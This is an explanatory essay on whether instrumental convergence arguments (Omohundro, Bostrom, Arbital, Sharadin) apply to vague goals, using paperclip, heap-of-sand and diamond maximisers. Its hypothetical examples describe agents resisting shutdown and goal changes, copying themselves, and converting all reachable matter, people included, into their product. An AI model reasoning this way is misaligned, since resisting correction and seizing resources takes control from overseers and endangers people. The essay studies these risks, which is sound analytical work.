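# Does instrumental convergence apply to vague goals such as maximising novelty or diamond?

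## What does the instrumental convergence argument say, and what does it assume about a goal?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals. An agent is anything that picks actions to bring something about, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. Its final goal is what it pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to something else it wants. For example, people who want very different things from life nearly all want money, because money helps them get those things. Similarly, whatever a capable machine's final goal is, the machine will probably have a use for staying in operation, keeping that goal, getting better at its work and acquiring energy and materials.

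The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for instrumental convergence in 2008, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the argument into a general thesis in 2012. The usual example is an imaginary AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible, which is a very definite goal. "Maximise novelty" is looser because it leaves open what counts as new. "Maximise the amount of diamond" depends on a view of matter that an agent might later revise, so it is less exact than it looks. Whether the argument applies to such goals depends on what it assumes about a goal.

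Most versions of it use the language of decision theory. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent seldom knows for certain where a plan will lead, so it multiplies the utility U of each possible outcome o by the probability of that outcome under the plan π, and adds up the results:

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

A plan's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A maximiser is an agent that picks the plan with the highest expected utility. Suppose utility is the number of paperclips, and the agent can have either 40 clips for certain or an even chance of 100 or none. It takes the gamble, because the expected utility is 50 rather than 40. Saying that such an agent "wants" or "prefers" something describes only this ranking and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

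### From a chess robot to a general thesis

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. His running example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess, and Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference presentation, explains the reasoning. Better algorithms would help the robot in every later game, so it ranks self-improvement very highly. A faulty change that altered its goal would spoil every later game, so the robot has reason to study its own workings and write its goal down explicitly before changing itself, and to guard that goal. It can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it will act to prevent that too. More space, time, energy and matter would help it do almost anything better, including playing chess.

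Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Later, in *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) put efficiency in its own group and gave more detailed examples of what the chess robot might do. It could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It could keep copies of itself in different places, so that no single accident would stop it from playing chess. It would also resist an instruction to play checkers as well, because that would take time from chess.

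Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the list. He argues that certain means would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five: self-preservation, "goal-content integrity" (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He also argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an observer cannot infer a machine's goal from its intelligence alone. The observer can still predict that the machine is likely to pursue these means.

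He qualifies every item. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect one particular copy, so long as something with the same goal carries on. An agent may even rewrite its final goal, for instance to convince a trading partner that it will keep a bargain. Intelligence takes resources (a sea squirt larva digests part of its brain once it settles on a rock), and an agent with reliable advisers may not need much of its own. New technology may take more resources to develop than it returns. Resources may not be worth gathering for an agent that lacks efficient ways to collect and use them, or that arrives after its rivals have taken everything.

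Bostrom's strongest case is a superintelligence that has no rivals and can build self-replicating space probes. One successful launch would give it access to much of the reachable universe, so even a small benefit from extra matter would be reason enough to launch. He extends this to an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. Such an agent could still use distant matter to build computers that work out better uses for the planet, and to build defences around it.

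### The paperclip maximiser

The standard example is an agent that maximises paperclips. *Paperclip maximizer*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about making AI systems pursue what people intend, defines this agent exactly. Its utility depends only on paperclips, and is proportional to their number multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe.

An invented example shows how the means follow from the goal. Suppose the agent runs a factory that makes a million clips a year and will wear out after ten years, ignoring how long each clip lasts. There is an even chance that the owners will close the factory after the first year. If the agent carries on as usual, it can expect half of one million plus half of ten million, or 5.5 million clips. If it can rule out closure by using steel that would have made 100,000 clips, the expected total rises to 9.9 million.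 A maximiser would therefore choose to prevent closure, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

The same calculation applies to a change of goal. If the owners plan to reprogram the factory to make staples, every staple scores zero by the agent's present utility function, so preventing the change is worth as much as preventing closure. Better machines and a second source of steel also raise the total. When the ore runs out, the agent can use other matter, and its utility function makes no distinction between a hill, a hospital and a human body. The ranking never gives the agent a reason to stop, since any further matter, including other planets and stars, can become clips or help to protect the clips it has.

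The paperclip example is useful because little of it depends on the product being paperclips. If the factory made diamonds instead, none of these figures would change. Diamonds contain no iron, but the agent would still need energy, transport, good engineering and freedom from interference.

This agent values resources only for the clips they lead to. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* points out that the agent would not break up a working factory for parts while the factory still had clips to make.

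### When does a means count as convergent?

Bostrom's wording leaves a gap because he infers that many agents are likely to pursue a means from the fact that it would raise their chance of success. A means can help with a goal and still be a poor way of reaching it. In Arbital's example, a traveller could get to San Francisco by paying $20,000 for a plane ticket, but also by paying someone else $400. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* therefore doesn't count a means as a convergent strategy if another means would yield more paperclips.

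The main Arbital article divides all possible plans into those that include some means X, such as acquiring resources, and those that do not. It defines X as convergent if the best plans for most simply describable goals include it. A rough formal version starts with all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language and keeps the ones that can serve as utility functions. These programs must give a number to any described outcome in a realistic amount of computing time and be regular enough for an agent to search for good plans. X is convergent if it appears that the best findable plan includes X for at least 90% of them.

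Arbital describes the 90% as arbitrary, and the qualifier "it looks as though" matters because nobody has done the count. (Mathematicians have since proved theorems about "most goals", under their own definitions.) The argument for convergence on resources compares how much different plans would produce. Suppose an unopposed superintelligence could make 10^55 paperclips by spreading as far as possible and converting everything it reached. A paperclip maximiser would choose a plan that left the stars alone only if that plan produced more, and it is hard to imagine one that would. Honest trade with humans would produce more paperclips than doing nothing, but far fewer than 10^55.

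This definition includes only exact goals, because every member of the set is a program that returns a number for each outcome. The phrase "maximise novelty" is therefore not in the set, although many programs that someone might write to capture it are.

Arbital warns that convergence is a default with exceptions. An agent that wants paperclips made without superconductors will not build superconductors. In Arbital's example, someone who treasures a particular oak will not fell it for timber, however many other goals would favour felling it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, sets aside "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off because they are irrelevant to most real systems. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the goal of using as few resources as possible, and the case of two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one may do best to destroy itself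 and let the other pursue the goal alone. The share of all goals that favour acquiring resources is a reasonable guide to an agent about which we know nothing, but if we know that an agent wants to maximise novelty or diamond, we have to examine that goal.

Instrumental convergence also does not require a separate drive for power. Nearly everyone on an aeroplane has bought a ticket, but they did so because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they have a general urge to buy tickets. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for this reason. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, but nobody feels a drive to do it. A strong chess program usually protects its pawns but gives one up when that leads to checkmate. Similarly, an agent may decline resources or accept its own destruction when doing so better serves its final goal.

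### The extra-resources condition

Arbital uses an extra-resources condition to test how much an agent would take. The condition holds if, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more unit of energy or matter, where the unit is as small as a joule. The goals of making paperclips and diamonds seem to meet it, since a little more energy should raise the expected total at least slightly. So does the goal of keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible, because any spare energy can go into fortifications. Another star's worth might raise the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. A gain of any size is enough, since the utility function does not penalise using the star.

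The condition is sufficient for an agent to use everything it can reach. Suppose a maximiser chose a plan that left one usable joule idle. By the condition, some plan that uses one joule more has a higher expected utility. Then the chosen plan was not the best one, and a maximiser would not have chosen it. (Strictly, the condition can cover only plans that leave something over. Where the supply is finite, nothing improves on the best plan that uses all of it, and where the supply has no limit, there is no best plan to choose.)

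This condition is not necessary for an agent to use up all its resources, though. Suppose that a paperclip takes exactly ten joules to make, that a part-made clip is worth nothing, and that the agent can reach 100 joules in all. The condition fails for the plan that makes nine clips with 90 joules, because one more joule makes only a tenth of a clip, so no plan that uses 91 joules is better. The best plan still uses all 100 joules, because the remaining ten together make a tenth clip.

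An agent can also have reason to gather many resources without having reason to gather all of them. If its goal is to complete one enormous calculation, it may need a thousand times its present computing power but no more. An agent's reasons to survive and to preserve its goal do not depend on the condition. The chess robot, for example, has a reason to stay switched on even if extra energy would not improve its chess. So a goal that does not meet the condition, as many limited goals do not, may still lead to some of the behaviour on Bostrom's list.

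### What the argument needs

Put together, the argument for seeking resources makes five demands on an agent and its goal.

1. The agent chooses plans for their results. It also has to understand enough to connect means with ends, for example that it is a program and achieves more on better hardware. Arbital allows for a substitute: if extra computing power has repeatedly led to success, training by trial and error could reinforce the habit of seeking it without any such insight.

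2. It has a ranking of outcomes. Omohundro argues that capable agents will tend to acquire a consistent one. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources, so a system able to inspect itself has a reason to remove the flaw. Bostrom is more cautious about the parallel argument for consistent beliefs. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having a few incoherent ones, and tidying them up takes effort.

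3. The ranking keeps rising with more resources, at least well past what the agent already has. The extra-resources condition is the extreme form of this.

4. The horizon is long enough for the means to pay off. Bostrom's argument for survival begins with a goal that extends some way into the future. An agent that cares only about the next minute gains nothing from a mine that opens in ten years. A milder preference for the near future has less effect than one might expect. Bostrom points out that a discount on later gains applies equally to later costs, so an agent that discounts the future could still find each new probe worth sending.

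5. No cheaper alternative does the job as well. The broader the means, the easier this is to believe. "Acquire resources" has few rivals, whereas "mine ore with pickaxes" has many.

Arguments for the other means drop or weaken some of these assumptions. For example, an agent with a modest goal for the year 2100 has a reason to survive until then, or to leave a reliable successor, even if it needs no more energy than it has today.

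### Usefulness, pursuit and harm

Accounts of instrumental convergence often treat three claims as one, though each needs separate support: that certain means are useful for most goals, that capable agents will pursue those means, and that people will be harmed as a result.

The easiest claim to accept is that some subgoals, such as acquiring resources, are useful for many different goals. An agent will pursue them only if it acts on a ranking of outcomes, sees that they serve its goal and finds no better option. Whether an AI pursues them also depends on what people choose to build. Arbital explicitly describes convergence as a property of the range of possible agents, not a forecast about any laboratory, which might deliberately build a system with narrow tasks and a penalty for side effects.

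Predicting that an agent will cause harm requires further assumptions. Omohundro's chess robot becomes a killer because a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it and nothing in its utility function counts against murder. The robot must also be able to win that conflict. Bostrom grants that an agent devoted to calculating the digits of pi might promote human welfare for as long as that was the best way to get more digits, but he worries about what it would do afterwards. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI which could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity has less motive to attack than a very powerful one, and that its choice depends heavily on how well it expects to do by cooperating. One can therefore accept everything Omohundro and Bostrom write about useful means and still think that such an AI would trade instead of attacking.

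The claim that these means are useful for most goals allows exceptions, so a vague goal doesn't refute it. Vagueness can, however, make it doubtful that the means are useful for that particular goal. It can cast doubt on the claim about harm only indirectly, by keeping the agent from seeking power or by allowing a reading of the goal that gives weight to people.

A vague goal could weaken the argument most at the pursuit step, because pursuing a goal requires ranking plans. If the wording of the goal doesn't determine how a plan that gathers matter ranks against one that doesn't, there are no utilities to sum, and the choice has to depend on something else in the agent's design. But not all vagueness affects that comparison. An agent might not know whether a cloudy, half-formed crystal counts as diamond and still rank a planet's worth of clear diamonds above a single diamond ring.

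## In what ways can a goal be vague, and which of them matter to the argument?

People call a goal vague when they can't tell exactly what it requires. Philosophers use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. People also call goals vague because of at least four other problems, and these don't all affect the argument for instrumental convergence in the same way. An agent that has some sand and is told to make a heap can illustrate most of them.

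### Five things that people call vagueness

The goal "make a heap" has borderline cases. Three grains are not a heap and a well-piled million are, but no particular grain seems to make the difference. An agent that doesn't know how many grains it has piled up can count them. But if it knows it has piled up 150 and wonders whether they make a heap, counting again won't help, because the doubt comes from the vagueness of the word "heap".

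"Make the largest heap" doesn't specify whether the largest heap is the heaviest, the tallest or the one that covers the most ground. "Novel" is underspecified in the same way, since a fact can be new to a child but not to her teacher, or new this year but not this century. Choosing a measure or comparison group doesn't remove the borderline cases. For example, a man can be borderline tall even when compared only with eighteenth-century Frenchmen.

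The goal "pile up sand" states no amount and no stopping point. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), the philosopher Kit Fine distinguishes vagueness from generality, and he would class this as generality. Suppose a rule counts whole numbers above 15 as "nice" and those below 13 as not nice, but leaves out 13, 14 and 15. Then "nice" is vague, because its meaning is incomplete. If the rule instead counts a number as nice if and only if it is above 15, "nice" is general, because it covers infinitely many numbers and leaves no doubt about which ones. An agent might read "pile up sand" as "pile up some sand", which takes a minute, or as "pile up as much sand as possible", which could occupy it for as long as there is sand to fetch. Both readings can be exact, and the choice between them affects the agent's need for resources far more than doubt about what counts as a pile.

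A word can also turn out to refer to nothing. Chemists once thought that a substance called phlogiston escaped from burning objects, but it doesn't exist, so nobody could pile it up. Fine separates this from vagueness too. Speakers can complete a vague word's meaning by deciding how to extend it, but a word that refers to nothing needs a different meaning. An agent that revises its physics could discover that its word "diamond" refers to nothing.

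Finally, some goals produce outcomes that an agent cannot compare. If an agent is told to make a beautiful heap, a steep smooth cone may be neither more beautiful, less beautiful, nor equally beautiful compared with a low rippled dune. A slightly smoother cone would be more beautiful than the first cone, but still not more beautiful than the dune.

### A blurred threshold can make an agent do more

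The goals "make a heap" and "make the heap larger" both contain the vague word "heap". But if "larger" means heavier, an agent can tell that another shovelful of sand makes the heap larger without knowing how much sand counts as a heap. The second goal therefore has a clear direction, and more energy and transport will keep improving the result as long as there is sand to collect. "Make a heap" gives the agent no such reason to continue once it has something that is clearly a heap.

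A blurred threshold can make an agent less relaxed about its goal. Suppose an agent that wants to make a heap thinks some exact number of grains is enough, but doesn't know which, and considers every number from 101 to 200 equally likely. If it stops at 150 grains, it has an even chance of having made a heap. Each further grain raises that chance by one percentage point, so a maximiser will continue to 200 as long as it values a heap more than a hundred times as much as what it gives up to add a grain. Similarly, a ferry owner has a reason to continue repairs until the ferry is clearly seaworthy.

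This calculation treats vagueness as ignorance. Epistemicists, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, hold this view of vagueness. They think a vague term has a sharp threshold, but nobody can know where it lies. An agent could also be unsure what the person who gave the instruction meant, and this would have the same effect whatever the right theory of vagueness is.

The overshoot is limited, though. In the example, the 201st grain adds nothing, so the agent has no reason to keep collecting sand. With real words, the borderline region has blurred edges of its own (some piles are borderline cases of being borderline), so an agent might add a few more grains, but the gain soon becomes tiny. Not every blurred threshold favours doing more. "Make a small heap" is blurred at both ends, so an agent that wants to be sure will aim for the middle.

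### Testing a plan on every sharpening

An agent does not always need to settle what its goal means. The main idea comes from Fine's 1975 paper, whose theory is now known as supervaluationism. On this theory, a vague sentence is true if and only if it is true on every sharpening, meaning every permissible way of making it completely precise. A sentence that is true on some sharpenings and false on others is neither true nor false.

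Fine considers all the sharpenings together because we can't work out the status of a compound sentence from the status of its parts. Suppose a blob's colour is on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are then both indefinite. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" is also indefinite, because it amounts to "the blob is pink". But "the blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both, even though it too joins two indefinite parts with "and". We have to ask how the words can become precise together, and no permissible sharpening makes the blob both pink and red.

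The same kind of restriction explains why a word can have a blurred threshold but a clear direction. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, excludes any sharpening that counts a borderline patch as red but not a redder one. Likewise, no permissible sharpening of "heap" counts a pile of 150 grains as a heap but not a pile of 160 with the same shape.

A test for plans follows in three steps.

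1. Each sharpening s of the goal gives every outcome o an exact utility U_s(o). A plan π therefore has one expected utility, EU_s(π), for each sharpening.

2. Suppose EU_s(A) is greater than EU_s(B) on every sharpening. Then "plan A serves the goal better than plan B" is true on every sharpening, and so, by Fine's account, it is true.

3. Williams describes a dominance principle that connects this with choice. If an action fails to maximise expected utility on every sharpening, the agent may not choose it. Plan B always does worse than A, so B is out.

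If A includes some means that B lacks, such as extra equipment, the agent has a reason to prefer the plan with that means before it knows exactly what its goal requires. Suppose its goal is to make the largest heap it can in a week. It can hire a digger and haul in more sand, or it can use a shovel. These are the expected results, in invented but realistic figures:

| Plan | By weight | By height | By ground covered |
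|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a digger | 30 tonnes | 2 metres | 28 square metres |
| Use a shovel | 4 tonnes | 1 metre | 7 square metres |
| Better plan | Digger | Digger | Digger |

The digger passes the test. The agent compares the plans only within each column, so it doesn't have to decide how many tonnes are worth a metre of height.

If the instruction is to make the best heap, evenness of shape might be a permissible measure too:

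| Plan | By weight | By height | By evenness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a digger | 30 tonnes | 2 metres | 3 |
| Use a shovel | 4 tonnes | 1 metre | 8 |
| Better plan | Digger | Digger | Shovel |

The test now fails because the digger does better on only two of the three sharpenings, and the test requires all of them. But the digger could still be useful for making the best heap. A third plan might use the digger for hauling and a rake for finishing, with an expected result of 25 tonnes, 1.9 metres and a score of 9 for evenness. That plan beats the shovel in every column. The digger would be ruled out altogether only if, on some sharpening, machinery itself spoiled the result, for example because only heaps made by hand counted.

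A means can also be worth having even when no single plan is best on every sharpening of a vague goal. The tallest heap of sand and the widest heap have different shapes, but an agent needs to move a lot of sand to build either. Arbital makes a similar point about finding a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. An observer who doesn't know the machine's purpose can still infer that someone designed it, because superconducting cables would serve many possible purposes. Each sharpening of a vague goal is an exact goal, and a means that serves widely different goals will often serve every sharpening of the same vague goal.

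The value of a means, however, depends on how the agent uses it. If the goal turns out to be height and the agent has used its digger to spread the sand thinly, it would have done better with a shovel. So the test has to compare whole plans, including how the agent will choose a shape later.

The test is less controversial than supervaluationism, the theory behind it. Critics object, for instance, that the theory makes "there is a smallest number of grains that makes a heap" true, since each sharpening has such a number, although no number is the smallest on all of them. Fine later proposed a different approach. But an epistemicist can also use the test, because if exactly one sharpening is correct and nobody can know which, a plan that wins on all of them wins on the correct one.

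### When the sharpenings disagree

In Williams's example of disagreement, a man called Alpha is about to enter a machine that will alter him drastically. The person who comes out will be called Omega, and it will be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. He can invest money that will make Omega rich, or spend it on a party now. If Omega is Alpha, investing has a utility of 100 and the party has a utility of 10. If Omega is someone else, investing has a utility of −100 and the party −90. Alpha can't average the two sets of utilities as he would for a coin toss, because there is no further fact about which set is right.

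Williams takes one rule, Caprice, from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. It permits any action that is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may invest or refuse. Williams adds another rule, Randomize, under which the agent chooses each action with a probability equal to the share of sharpenings that favour it. With the second table above, and only those two plans available, an agent following Randomize would hire the digger two times out of three. Williams's *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* extends his approach to choices between conflicting values, so that approach may also cover some outcomes that seem impossible to compare.

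Whether a blurred threshold makes an agent overshoot depends on how the agent handles borderline cases. Suppose each grain carries a small penalty. On the sharpening where 130 grains make a heap, the best plan is to pile up exactly 130, and likewise for each threshold from 101 to 200. An agent that follows Randomize will therefore pile up about 150 grains on average, whereas the earlier agent, which treated the threshold as an unknown fact, went to 200.

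Williams also considers an agent that decides arbitrarily how to read its vague goal when it has to act, and in doing so makes a genuine judgement. If it keeps to that judgement, it will behave like an agent with an exact goal. A vague instruction would then restrain it only if it settled on a modest sharpening of the goal.

### Does acquiring resources promote a goal?

A separate objection is to the claim that resources help with almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) reconstructs Bostrom's argument from two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. The second is that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have. Sharadin accepts that the conclusion follows, but argues that whether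 the second premise is true depends on what "promote" means. He examines two accounts of promotion and finds that neither supports the premise.

On the probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline. The baseline is hard to choose, but one candidate is the chance of success just before the agent acts. Sharadin imagines an academic, Artie, who has a 95% chance of tenure if they publish regularly, 75% if they publish sporadically and 0.1% if they never publish. Artie will very probably publish regularly, so their chance beforehand is about 91%. By this baseline, publishing sporadically sets back Artie's goal, although it is far better than publishing nothing. Sharadin's solution is to compare actions with each other, so that publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

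The same correction applies to resources. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but Sharadin considers this harmless unless those are an agent's only options. In his analogy, almost anyone has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison, but this is alarming only if they must choose between the two. It would be worrying if acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones promoted almost any goal, but he thinks this is false. For example, if he wants to buy a stick of gum from the corner shop, having a million dollars helps him no more than having one.

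On the fit-based account, an action promotes a goal by making the world match the goal's content more closely. If Sia wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world in which she has counted 99% of them fits her goal better than one in which she has counted half, so each grain she counts promotes the goal. Acquiring a power station without counting more grains does not, because the world fits her goal no better than before. A defender of Bostrom could reply that the power station makes a complete count more likely, but Sharadin answers that this reply relies on the probabilistic account and so faces the same difficulties.

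He concludes that an agent's reasons depend on the particular content of its goals, and that arguments from instrumental convergence don't show that building superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. He also considers open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi. He argues that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended, and that even for these goals, having extreme resources may be better while pursuing them is not, because the pursuit is harder and can fail in ways that a modest plan cannot.

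Sharadin's objection is strong against the claim that resources help with almost any goal, but it has less force once we know the goal. A maximiser already compares each plan with its alternatives, and the extra-resources condition concerns the comparison Sharadin demands, between more resources and fewer. His gum goal fails that condition, while a goal of making paperclips seems to meet it. The point about fit also weakens if fit includes later results. In *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, Sharadin and Dellsén define expected fit as a weighted sum over an action's possible outcomes, which closely resembles expected utility. By that measure, buying a digger can promote the goal of a larger heap before the digger has moved any sand.

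Vague goals make Sharadin's difficulty worse in some comparisons but not in others. For "make a heap", the possible thresholds again run from 101 to 200 grains. Piling up 150 grains rather than 120 turns failure into success on 30 of the 100 sharpenings and makes no difference on the other 70, so it is indeterminate whether doing so promotes the goal. But 200 grains succeed on every sharpening, so piling up a million rather than 200 definitely doesn't promote it. Sharadin is therefore right about this goal, even though its threshold is vague. If the goal is instead "make the largest heap", a million grains in a similar shape beat 200 by weight, height and ground covered.

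The comparison becomes harder when more sand brings more risk. Suppose the agent can have a heap of 10 tonnes for certain, or an even chance of 30 tonnes or nothing. If a heap's value is proportional to its weight, the gamble is better, because its expected weight is 15 tonnes. If value rises with the square root of the weight, the certain heap is better, at about 3.2 against 2.7. Both rules make "a heavier heap is better" precise, and they rank every pair of heaps the same way, but they disagree about the gamble. A clear direction is therefore enough to favour more resources when an agent can get them safely, but it doesn't determine how much risk the agent should take.

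## Does the argument apply to maximising the amount of diamond?

The diamond maximiser is an imaginary agent that turns as much of the universe as it can into diamond. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) posed it as an open problem in *Diamond maximizer*, an article on Arbital. The task is to describe a program that would create about as much diamond as physics allows. The description may assume far more computing power than anyone could build, because the aim is to find out whether people can state such a program at all.

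He chose diamond because it seemed easy to define. Human values are too complex for any short description to cover, and this alone might explain why nobody knows how to give a machine a good goal. A goal about diamond removes that complexity, so if nobody can write that program either, some of the difficulty must come from elsewhere. The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented under the article that he doubted the problem was much easier than the one people care about.

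Yudkowsky's example assumes from the start that the agent wants as much diamond as possible. He did not design it to test instrumental convergence. Whether the goal gives an agent reason to seek resources depends on how he measures diamond.

### What counts as diamond, and for how long

Yudkowsky defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds (bonds in which atoms share electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. This definition fits the structure of real diamond, in which each carbon atom has four nearest neighbours at the corners of a tetrahedron (mineralogy exercise from the science education centre SERC, 2006).

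The utility function also counts time:

U = Σ τᵢ

Here τᵢ is the total time that carbon atom i spends with four such bonds, and the sum covers every carbon atom in the history of the universe. One atom that stays in a diamond for a thousand years therefore contributes as much as a thousand atoms that stay for one. (The relevant time is what a clock travelling with the atom would show, so an agent that shipped diamond at close to the speed of light would lose some of its score.)

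Yudkowsky leaves the reader to decide exactly what counts as a bond and how to count bonded atoms in a quantum system. He thinks any exact definition will do, as long as the highest score goes to something people would recognise as diamond.

His definition includes a few things that are clearly not diamond. Each molecule of neopentane, a flammable gas, has five carbon atoms, and the middle one is bonded to the other four, so a fifth of the carbon in neopentane counts as diamond. This error wouldn't mislead a maximiser, because nearly all of the same carbon would count if it were in a large diamond crystal. An earlier draft, which is in the edit history on LessWrong, a forum with a copy of the article, had a more serious error. It required bonds to "exactly three" other carbon atoms. Carbon atoms in graphite, the material in pencils, have three such bonds, so an agent with that goal would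 have made graphite. A reader pointed out the mistake.

### Carbon and energy

The argument that an agent would seek resources assumes that the agent chooses plans for their results and ranks outcomes. The diamond maximiser is stipulated to choose plans this way, and the formula for U provides the ranking. The formula also determines the agent's attitude to risk, which a phrase like "the heavier the better" leaves open. Because U is a plain sum, the agent would prefer a 50% chance of 30 tonnes of diamond to a certain 10 tonnes, if both would last equally long.

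The argument also requires that more resources keep leading to higher-ranked outcomes. A tonne of carbon contains about 5 × 10^28 atoms, which limits how much diamond it can form at any one time. A paperclip maximiser could get more clips from a tonne of steel by making each one smaller, but a diamond maximiser can't shrink atoms. Better technology would help it waste less carbon and work faster. Once it has no more waste to cut, it can only have more diamond by getting more carbon, so it would still need to acquire matter.

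A rough calculation shows that energy also meets an even stricter test, the extra-resources condition. A carat of diamond (a fifth of a gram) contains about 10^22 atoms. Even if a wasteful factory spends a thousand kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 billion joules, per carat, each further joule adds nearly three trillion atoms on average. Adding an atom of diamond takes so little energy that the problem of the part-made paperclip doesn't arise, at least while the agent has carbon to work with.

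When pure carbon runs short, the agent can extract more from limestone, forests and the carbon dioxide in the air. As with paperclips, the formula makes no exception for people, whose bodies are roughly a fifth carbon. The agent could also make new carbon if it mastered the fusion process that stars use to make carbon from helium. It could then convert the hydrogen and helium that make up most ordinary matter. Other elements would still be useful for machines and shielding. According to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a successful diamond maximiser would turn most of the mass in the universe into carbon and arrange it into diamonds.

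### Time and the existing stock

The formula covers the whole history of the universe, so slow preparation has time to increase the total. Suppose, for simplicity, that only the next hundred years count. The agent can make one tonne of diamond a year, or first take ten years to build a plant that then makes 100 tonnes a year. The first plan yields about 5,000 tonne-years of diamond, since each tonne exists for 50 years on average. The second yields about 405,000.

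Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, instead imagine rating a system by how much diamond its environment contains after it has acted. The plant also wins by this measure, with 9,000 tonnes against 100. But an agent scored this way at the end of the century loses nothing by keeping its carbon in another form until the last moment, whereas Yudkowsky's agent gains from every year that a finished crystal exists.

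Counting time also gives the agent a direct reason to protect diamond. IUPAC, the international body that standardises chemical terms, describes diamond as metastable at atmospheric pressure, meaning that it can last even though graphite is more stable. Above 1900 kelvin, at low pressure and without air, diamond quickly turns into graphite. Hot diamond also burns in oxygen, so the agent would have to keep its crystals cool and away from oxygen. It could go on protecting them long after it had used all the carbon within reach.

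The agent's reason to preserve diamonds applies to all of them, including those it didn't make. A diamond in someone's ring already counts, so the agent gains nothing just by owning it. It has a reason to take the ring only if it can keep the stone safe for longer or put it to better use. The agent's own survival also matters indirectly, because there would probably be less diamond without the agent or a successor with the same goal.

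### Borderline diamonds

"Diamond" still has borderline cases, and different sharpenings lead to different final products. Most of them hardly affect what the agent does first.

| Possible sharpening | Final product | Early plan |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon-14 doesn't count | Crystals without a very rare kind of carbon | No real change |
| Only carbon-12 counts | Crystals of one isotope | Somewhat more energy, for sorting atoms |
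| Impure or strained crystals don't count | Purer crystals with fewer flaws | Somewhat more energy, for refining |
| Other four-bond lattices count | Whichever lattice is cheapest or lasts longest | No real change |
| Only typically diamond-shaped stones count | Separate cut stones instead of solid masses | Somewhat more energy, for cutting |
| Only natural diamonds count | No manufactured diamond | Guarding stones replaces making them |

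Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12 but forms the same chemical bonds, and Yudkowsky's definition includes it. An agent that had learned the word "carbon" before it knew about neutrons would have to decide whether carbon-14 counts, which Arbital compares to asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. The answer would barely change the agent's plans, since only about one carbon atom in a trillion in the air is carbon-14. Even if carbon-14 counted, a maximiser might leave it out because it slowly decays into nitrogen. A nitrogen atom inside a crystal removes five atoms from the score, because it replaces one carbon atom and leaves that atom's four neighbours with only three carbon bonds each.

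Excluding carbon-13 would matter more, because it makes up about 1.1% of natural carbon. If only carbon-12 atoms with four carbon-12 neighbours counted, an ordinary diamond would lose about 5% of its score (0.989⁵ ≈ 0.95). The agent would then have a reason to sort carbon atoms by isotope, but it would still need to obtain the carbon first.

Impure crystals raise the same issue as nitrogen from decay. With strained crystals, it is unclear how far a bond can stretch and still be a bond. An agent that is unsure can grow crystals without much strain, which count under every sharpening of "diamond". That takes extra care and perhaps extra energy, so the vague threshold again makes the agent do slightly more.

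The choice of lattice could change which material Yudkowsky's agent makes, but not how much carbon it collects. IUPAC defines diamond as cubic and lists lonsdaleite separately, as a hexagonal "diamond-like structure". Atoms in lonsdaleite also have four carbon neighbours, so Yudkowsky's formula scores them the same as atoms in diamond. If lonsdaleite were easier to make, the agent might therefore make it instead, even though chemists don't call it diamond.

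Very small crystals are another borderline case. The textbook chapter *Description of Diamondoids* treats diamondoids, tiny carbon cages with hydrogen on the outside, as nanometre-sized diamonds. The smallest, adamantane, scores zero under Yudkowsky's definition because none of its ten carbon atoms is bonded to four others. Atoms on the surface of any diamond crystal also have too few carbon neighbours to count, so his agent has a reason to prefer a few large crystals to many small ones.

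An agent maximising the number of diamonds would instead make the smallest crystals that qualified. Soares (2015) makes a similar point in *The Value Learning Problem* about a system that maximises the number of human-shaped objects that look happy, which would get the highest count by making the smallest objects. The agent making tiny diamonds would still start by looking for carbon and energy, as would one making diamonds the size of boulders.

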